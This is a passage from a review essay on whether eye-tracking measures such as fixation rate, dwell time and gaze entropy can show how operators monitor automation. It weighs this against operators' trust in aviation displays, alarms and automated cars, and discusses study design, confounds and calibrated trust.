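They also need a standard for how thorough a look should be, because thorough looks take longer. Suppose a quick look has a 50% chance of revealing a failure, while a thorough look has a 90% chance but takes twice as long. As in the earlier example, two ten-second failures occur in ten minutes, the monitor looks at random moments, and missing a failure is as bad as making 100 quick looks. If each monitor looks at the best rate for their type of look, the total loss equals 181 quick looks for someone who only looks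 quickly and 187 for someone who only looks thoroughly. The quick monitor does slightly better, so brief looks are not necessarily careless.

That result depends on each look having an independent chance of revealing the failure. Someone convinced that nothing is wrong may miss it every time, in which case extra looks add little.

### Measuring what people take in

Fixation duration is the easiest measure to add because the eye tracker already records it. A longer fixation may mean that a person is processing more, but a short one is ambiguous. Mumaw and Billman note that skilled pilots may need less time to read an instrument, so a brief fixation could reflect expertise.

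*What Eye Tracking Can Reveal about Dynamic Decision-Making* analyzed almost 10,000 decisions about the threat posed by aircraft on a radar screen. Eye movements explained 78% of the variation in how long a decision took, but did not predict whether it was correct. In comparisons between people, however, eye measures explained 46% of the differences in accuracy. Fixation duration mainly indicated how people searched for information, while pupil dilation was more informative about the quality of their decisions.

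On this evidence, fixation duration cannot show whether someone noticed a particular failure. The 46% figure also needs confirmation with new participants, because a regression with several measures explains some variation by chance. With 31 people and six measures unrelated to the outcome, such a regression would explain 20% on average.

Asking people what they saw is more direct. In one method Mumaw and Billman describe, the experimenter briefly hides the display and asks the pilot for a current value. A pilot who fixated the airspeed two seconds earlier but cannot give it probably took in little from that look. Repeated questions can change behaviour, though, because pilots learn what the experimenter will ask and may watch it more closely.

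A surprise test at the end avoids this problem. Strayer and colleagues had people drive in a simulator, with or without a phone conversation, and afterwards tested whether they recognised billboards from the roadside. Researchers who also record gaze can limit such a test to billboards the driver fixated. The test works only once per person, and a driver may have noticed a billboard and then forgotten it.

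Planted failures test whether the person looks, notices and acts. Mumaw and Billman suggest that appropriate control actions may be the gold standard, since a pilot who corrects a mode has very probably seen and understood it. A missing action is much less informative. To find out what went wrong, researchers can combine it with the gaze recording and ask the person about the display as soon as the failure ends:

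| Fixated the failure? | Could report it? | Knew what it meant? | Likely reason for not acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | — | Did not look |
| Yes | No | — | Looked without noticing |
| Yes | Yes | No | Did not understand |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Expected the automation to act, or decided not to act |

Asking what the person expected the automation to do would help to separate the two explanations in the last row.

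This design needs about 80 fixated failures in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 60% in the share of fixated failures that participants notice, assuming that the failures are independent. At two failures every ten minutes, that takes almost seven hours of monitoring per condition, even if participants fixate every failure. Making failures more frequent would shorten the experiment but would teach participants to expect them. Spreading the failures over many participants shortens each session without making failures more frequent, but each participant then contributes too few to show whether that individual looks without noticing.

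## Whether gaze measures trust

A pilot who rarely looks at the autopilot may trust it or may be busy. Researchers often assume that the reason is trust. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of trust measures, describes the usual reasoning that the more often people look at the part of a display that shows the automation's work, the less they trust the automation. This reasoning makes it easy to treat a low fixation rate as evidence of too much trust. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, a US Army report (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), gives "complacency" as another name for excessive trust.

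Most researchers follow John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 definition of trust as the attitude that automation will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Complacency, in Moray's sense, concerns how often a person looks. A person can trust automation and still check it often because a failure would be disastrous, or distrust it and have no time to check. Gaze can therefore measure trust only if trust has a strong and consistent effect on looking.

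### From reliability to missed failures

The usual explanation is that people see automation work well and come to trust it, so they check it less and miss its failures. Each step needs its own evidence:

| Step | What researchers have to vary | What they have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability raises trust | The automation's reliability | Trust, before and after people see the automation work |
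| Trust reduces checking | Trust, with the same reliability and workload | Unprompted looks at the automation |
| Less checking causes misses | How often people look, with the same expectations | The share of failures that people catch |

It is hardest to show that trust reduces checking, because most things that change trust also change something else that could affect checking. When automation fails less often, people trust it more, but they also have good reason to check it less, whether or not they trust it.

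Even if reliability affects trust, trust affects looking, and looking affects detection, trust may be a poor predictor of who will miss a failure. If these relationships are linear and nothing else connects the variables, the correlation between reliability and detection is the product of the correlations at each step. Three correlations with a strength of 0.5 would give only 0.125. Bagheri and Jamieson found a correlation of −0.39 between trust and detection. By the same rule, looking alone would account for only about −0.19 (0.34 × −0.57), which suggests that trust and detection were also connected in some other way.

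### Trust ratings and missed failures

*The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004) reports two experiments in which participants did a manual flight task while monitoring a simulated aviation display for failures. Participants trusted the automation more when it was more reliable, and those who trusted it more monitored it less well. In the second experiment, Bailey also tested whether participants could detect a single automation failure over three sessions. Monitoring of highly reliable automation kept getting worse with experience, especially when the monitoring task was mentally demanding.

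Bailey and Mark Scerbo's 2007 article seems to describe the same experiments. According to Sato's *Exploring the Effects of Task Priority on Attention Allocation and Trust* (2020), Bailey and Scerbo compared automation that was 87% reliable with automation that was 98% reliable in the first experiment and 99.7% reliable in the second. Participants monitored gauges, digital readouts and the automation's mode. Automation that is 99.7% reliable fails about once in 333 events, compared with about once in eight at 87%.

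These results show that trust and detection are related, but not that people who trusted the automation more looked at it less. Reliability alone could explain the relationship if it both raises trust and makes failures so rare that people stop expecting them. *Effects Of Automation Reliability And Trust On System Monitoring Performance* (2018) supports this explanation. Participants used the Multi-Attribute Task Battery for three 30-minute trials, with automation that was 50% or 90% reliable. They monitored the more reliable automation less well, but trust appeared to have little effect.

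Trust ratings also did not predict behaviour in an experiment by Ranes and colleagues, in which seventeen military aviators could hand over parts of a simulated flight to automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. Neither their general tendency to trust technology nor the trust they reported after each trial predicted how much they used the automation. They were more likely to follow a prompt to use it when their workload was high. With so few aviators, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of trust. The result also concerns how much they used the automation, not whether they checked it.

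Foroughi and colleagues recorded gaze in their experiment with three automated displays. Participants divided their attention about equally between the displays throughout. If people's trust in each display had determined how often they checked it, they should have looked least at the 95% reliable display and most at the 70% reliable one. The researchers concluded that people trust a group of automated displays as a whole. Alternatively, participants may not have learned which display failed most often.

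### Busy people who looked less and trusted less

When workload is high, a low fixation rate can accompany low trust, although researchers usually take it as a sign of high trust. In *Automation trust and attention allocation in multitasking workspace*, Karpinsky, Chancey and colleagues (2018) had people track a target by hand while monitoring gauges with the help of an imperfect alarm. When tracking was harder, participants looked at the gauges less and reported less trust in the alarm, even though it was equally reliable in both conditions.

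In the first of Karpinsky and colleagues' two experiments, a statistical analysis suggested that a harder tracking task reduced looking partly by reducing trust. They could not replicate this in the second. The analysis also cannot easily establish whether lower trust or less looking came first. Participants who had less time to look might have trusted the alarm less because they saw less of what it did.

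Sato, Yamani and colleagues (2019), in *Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk*, repeated the comparison with 40 people and analysed data from 38. The alarm was 70% reliable. They told one group that anyone who performed poorly would have to repeat the experiment, but did not enforce this. Participants then rated their trust in three aspects of the alarm: its performance (what it does), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it).

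Harder tracking lowered the average rating of performance-based trust from 46.3 to 42.8 out of 60 in the group without the threat, but raised it from 45.2 to 48.5 in the group with it. The data were 4.6 times as likely if the effect of tracking difficulty differed between the groups as if it did not. The share of time participants spent looking at the gauges showed no clear difference between conditions. Trust may therefore have changed while looking stayed the same, but the gaze evidence was too weak to rule out a modest change in looking. Participants also rated the easy and hard versions as about equally demanding, so the comparison was a poor test of workload.

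A later experiment produced a much larger change in gaze. In *Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust*, Sato, Islam and colleagues (2022) added the fuel task and gave each participant a target for tracking error based on their practice session. One group had targets stricter than their practice average, so they had to put tracking first. The other group had more lenient targets, which left more attention for the gauges and fuel. The researchers analysed data from 34 people, who each did 20 minutes of easy tracking and 20 minutes of hard tracking.

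| | Easy tracking | Hard tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Dwell share, tracking | 32% | 46% |
| Dwell share, gauges | 13% | 11% |
| Dwell share, fuel | 45% | 36% |
| Performance-based trust, lenient tracking target | 45.5 | 40.4 |
| Performance-based trust, strict tracking target | 42.8 | 42.8 |

As in the 2018 experiments, people with a harder tracking task looked at the gauges less and trusted the alarm less on average. The article prints the two overall trust averages in reverse order, but the group averages make the direction clear. Sato and colleagues suggested that participants who looked less misjudged how reliable the alarm was, which lowered their trust. This reverses the usual explanation of complacency, in which trust affects how much people look.

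The comparison between the two groups fits neither account well. People with strict tracking targets spent 10% of their viewing time on the gauges, compared with 14% for those with lenient targets, but average trust was almost the same (42.8 and 43.0). The instructions therefore reduced looking without visibly changing trust. The researchers had also predicted that hard tracking would lower trust in the strict group and not in the lenient group, but the reverse happened.

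Looking less may raise or lower trust, depending on what the person would have seen. Someone who looks away misses evidence in the automation's favour if it is working properly, or evidence against it if it is silently failing. Participants in Bagheri and Jamieson's experiment may have missed evidence of failure in this way.

### Looks that have nothing to do with trust

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* cautions that a look at the automation is informative only when trust is relevant at that moment. People also look at a display because a light comes on, something moves or they have to operate a control there.

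In the 2022 experiment, these other reasons could explain nearly all the looking. Each 20-minute session had 28 true alarms and 12 false ones. For a true alarm, participants had to click on the red box, the green box and the faulty gauge. The average dwell share on the gauge panel was 11% to 13%, or 130 to 160 seconds, which is about three to four seconds per alarm. Participants took about three seconds just to make their first response, so they could have looked at the panel almost entirely to deal with alarms and hardly ever checked it unprompted.

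Participants also had little to gain from unprompted checks, because the alarm in the 2019 and 2022 experiments never missed a fault. They did not know this, but they could have waited for the red light without missing any faults, and then checked the gauges to see whether the alarm was genuine. The two experiments therefore provide evidence about workload, trust ratings and overall looking, but they cannot show whether trust makes people miss silent failures.

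### A less predictable gaze

Some researchers have looked for signs of trust in the order of fixations. They use gaze transition entropy, which is higher when it is harder to predict which area a person will look at next. Yamani and colleagues reanalysed data from one of the experiments by Sato and others and found that people with more performance-based trust had less predictable eye movements. Trust in the alarm's process or purpose showed no such relationship.

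This result could mean that trusting people scan the display aimlessly, or that they look at the automation more. Suppose someone chooses between the tracking task and the gauges at random for each fixation. If 5% of fixations go to the gauges, the entropy is 0.29 bits. If 15% do, it is 0.61 bits. Entropy rises here because the person looks at the gauges more often. Interpreting the correlation with trust therefore requires the fixation rates.

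Workload also affects entropy. Cui and colleagues found that entropy fell when tracking required more continuous attention. If harder tracking lowers both trust and entropy, the two will be correlated even if neither affects the other. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* reports that attempts to infer trust from the location and pattern of eye movements have been inconsistent.

### Drivers who look at the road or at something else

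Driving studies provide the best-known evidence for gaze as a measure of trust. In *Keep your scanners peeled*, Hergeth, Lorenz and colleagues (2016) tracked the eyes of 35 people who did a visually demanding task while a simulated car drove itself. They compared how often the drivers monitored the automation with how much they said they trusted it. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes the relationship as inverse: drivers who reported more trust monitored less often. A demanding side task suits this question because each look at the automation takes time from something the driver has a reason to do.

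Wang (2018), in *Gaze behavior, skin conductance, and trust in automation*, also found that gaze was negatively associated with trust across the study. One group experienced an automated vehicle that drove perfectly, and the other experienced one that drove poorly. The first group reported more trust. Wang concluded that gaze appeared to be a reliable indicator of trust.

But the two groups saw different driving. If a car drifts out of its lane or brakes late, a sensible passenger watches the road, however much they say they trust the car. To separate trust from the response to bad driving, researchers would have to compare people who had the same vehicle, or show both groups the same stretch of good driving after their different experiences.

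Workload is a problem in driving studies too. In *Effects of automation trust in drivers’ visual distraction during automation*, a study of 48 drivers, those with high trust looked more at side tasks but also had a lower workload. Drivers who find the situation easy have more time for side tasks, and that ease may also increase their trust in the car.

The direction of the relationship also depends on where researchers draw the area of interest. In a simulator study of 34 people, *Investigating Shifts in Driver Attention and Trust Across Manual and Autonomous Driving*, Cai, Demir and colleagues found that those with higher trust made more fixations on displays inside the car. These fixations could be a form of monitoring if the display shows what the automation is doing, but they are distraction if it shows a film.

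### Differences between people and changes within a person

Most of the published correlations compare people with one another, while the usual explanation of complacency is about what happens to one person as their trust grows. The two can point in opposite directions, as in this invented example of three people who each rate their trust out of ten in two sessions:

| | Trust, session 1 | Looks per minute, session 1 | Trust, session 2 | Looks per minute, session 2 |
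|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Person B | 5 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Person C | 7 | 12 | 9 | 10 |

Everyone's trust rises by two points, and everyone looks less often. But the correlation across all six pairs of numbers is +0.66, because the people who trust the automation most also look most often. A researcher who reported only this correlation would conclude that trust makes people look more often.

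Researchers can separate the two relationships by splitting each rating into the person's own average and the departure from it:

looks = a + b₁ × (rating − person's average rating) + b₂ × (person's average rating)

In the example, b₁ is −1, so each extra point of trust within the same person goes with one fewer look per minute. The difference between people, b₂, is +2.

Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025), in *Automation to Autonomy*, followed 75 people over three sessions with a 70% reliable alarm. Performance-based trust increased over the sessions and participants looked at the gauge task less, as the usual explanation predicts. But participants also gained practice, and a practised person may need less time to read a gauge or respond to an alarm. The usual explanation would be more convincing if the people whose trust rose most also showed the largest drop in looking.

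Sato and colleagues also described the alarm to participants as either automation or autonomy, meaning a system that acts without human input. Trust rose and looking fell with both descriptions. A description that did change trust would better test whether gaze measures trust, because the alarm would stay the same.

Trust may also stop changing long before a failure occurs. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, trust in a reliable system rose slightly during the first drives and then stayed fairly stable. When the system failed at the end of the last drive, 19 of 22 drivers intervened only after they had passed a speed limit sign while exceeding the limit, and two hit an obstacle. It is unclear whether the small rise in trust was related to the late responses, because there was no similar failure on an early drive for comparison.

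### When less looking reflects well-calibrated trust

*Eye-Tracking Characteristics* defines calibrated trust as trust that matches the automation's actual capabilities. Overtrust is trust that exceeds those capabilities. Someone who learns that automation is dependable and then checks it less often may be responding correctly to the evidence.

The cost calculation for random looks shows why gaze alone cannot identify overtrust. For a person who acts on their own beliefs, expecting fewer failures lowers the best rate of looking in exactly the same way as a higher cost for each look. Suppose that ten-second failures actually occur seven times in ten minutes:

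| Failures the person expects in 10 minutes | Cost of a miss, in looks | Best mean gap between looks |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 100 | 4.1 s |
| 2 | 100 | 8.3 s |
| 7 | 29 | 8.3 s |

A person who looks every 8.3 seconds may overestimate the automation's reliability, as in the second row. Or they may know the true failure rate but have a tracking task so difficult that each look away from it does 3.5 times as much harm, as in the third row. Someone with the first row's beliefs and workload who looks only every 8.3 seconds is monitoring too little, but not because of overtrust.

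Researchers therefore need to know what failure rate a person expects and how much looking interferes with their other tasks before calling reduced looking well calibrated. The expected rate should be close to the true one, and the person should look about as often as that rate and their workload justify. Wickens and colleagues' drone pilots with a perfect alarm expected a failure rate close to the true one. Onnasch and colleagues' participants with the most reliable alarms expected too many failures, which is the opposite of overtrust.

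Trust questionnaires are a poor substitute for asking people how often they expect the automation to fail. In the 2025 experiment, Sato and colleagues suggested that repeated experience can help people calibrate their trust to the alarm's capability. But the questionnaire measures how much people agree with statements about relying on an aid, and a score of 44 out of 60 cannot be compared with a reliability of 70%. Trust that rises over three sessions could therefore be approaching the right level or passing it.

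Telling participants the true failure rate partway through an experiment would help separate the explanations. People who had overestimated the automation's reliability should start to look more often, while people who already knew the rate and were busy with other work should look as often as before.
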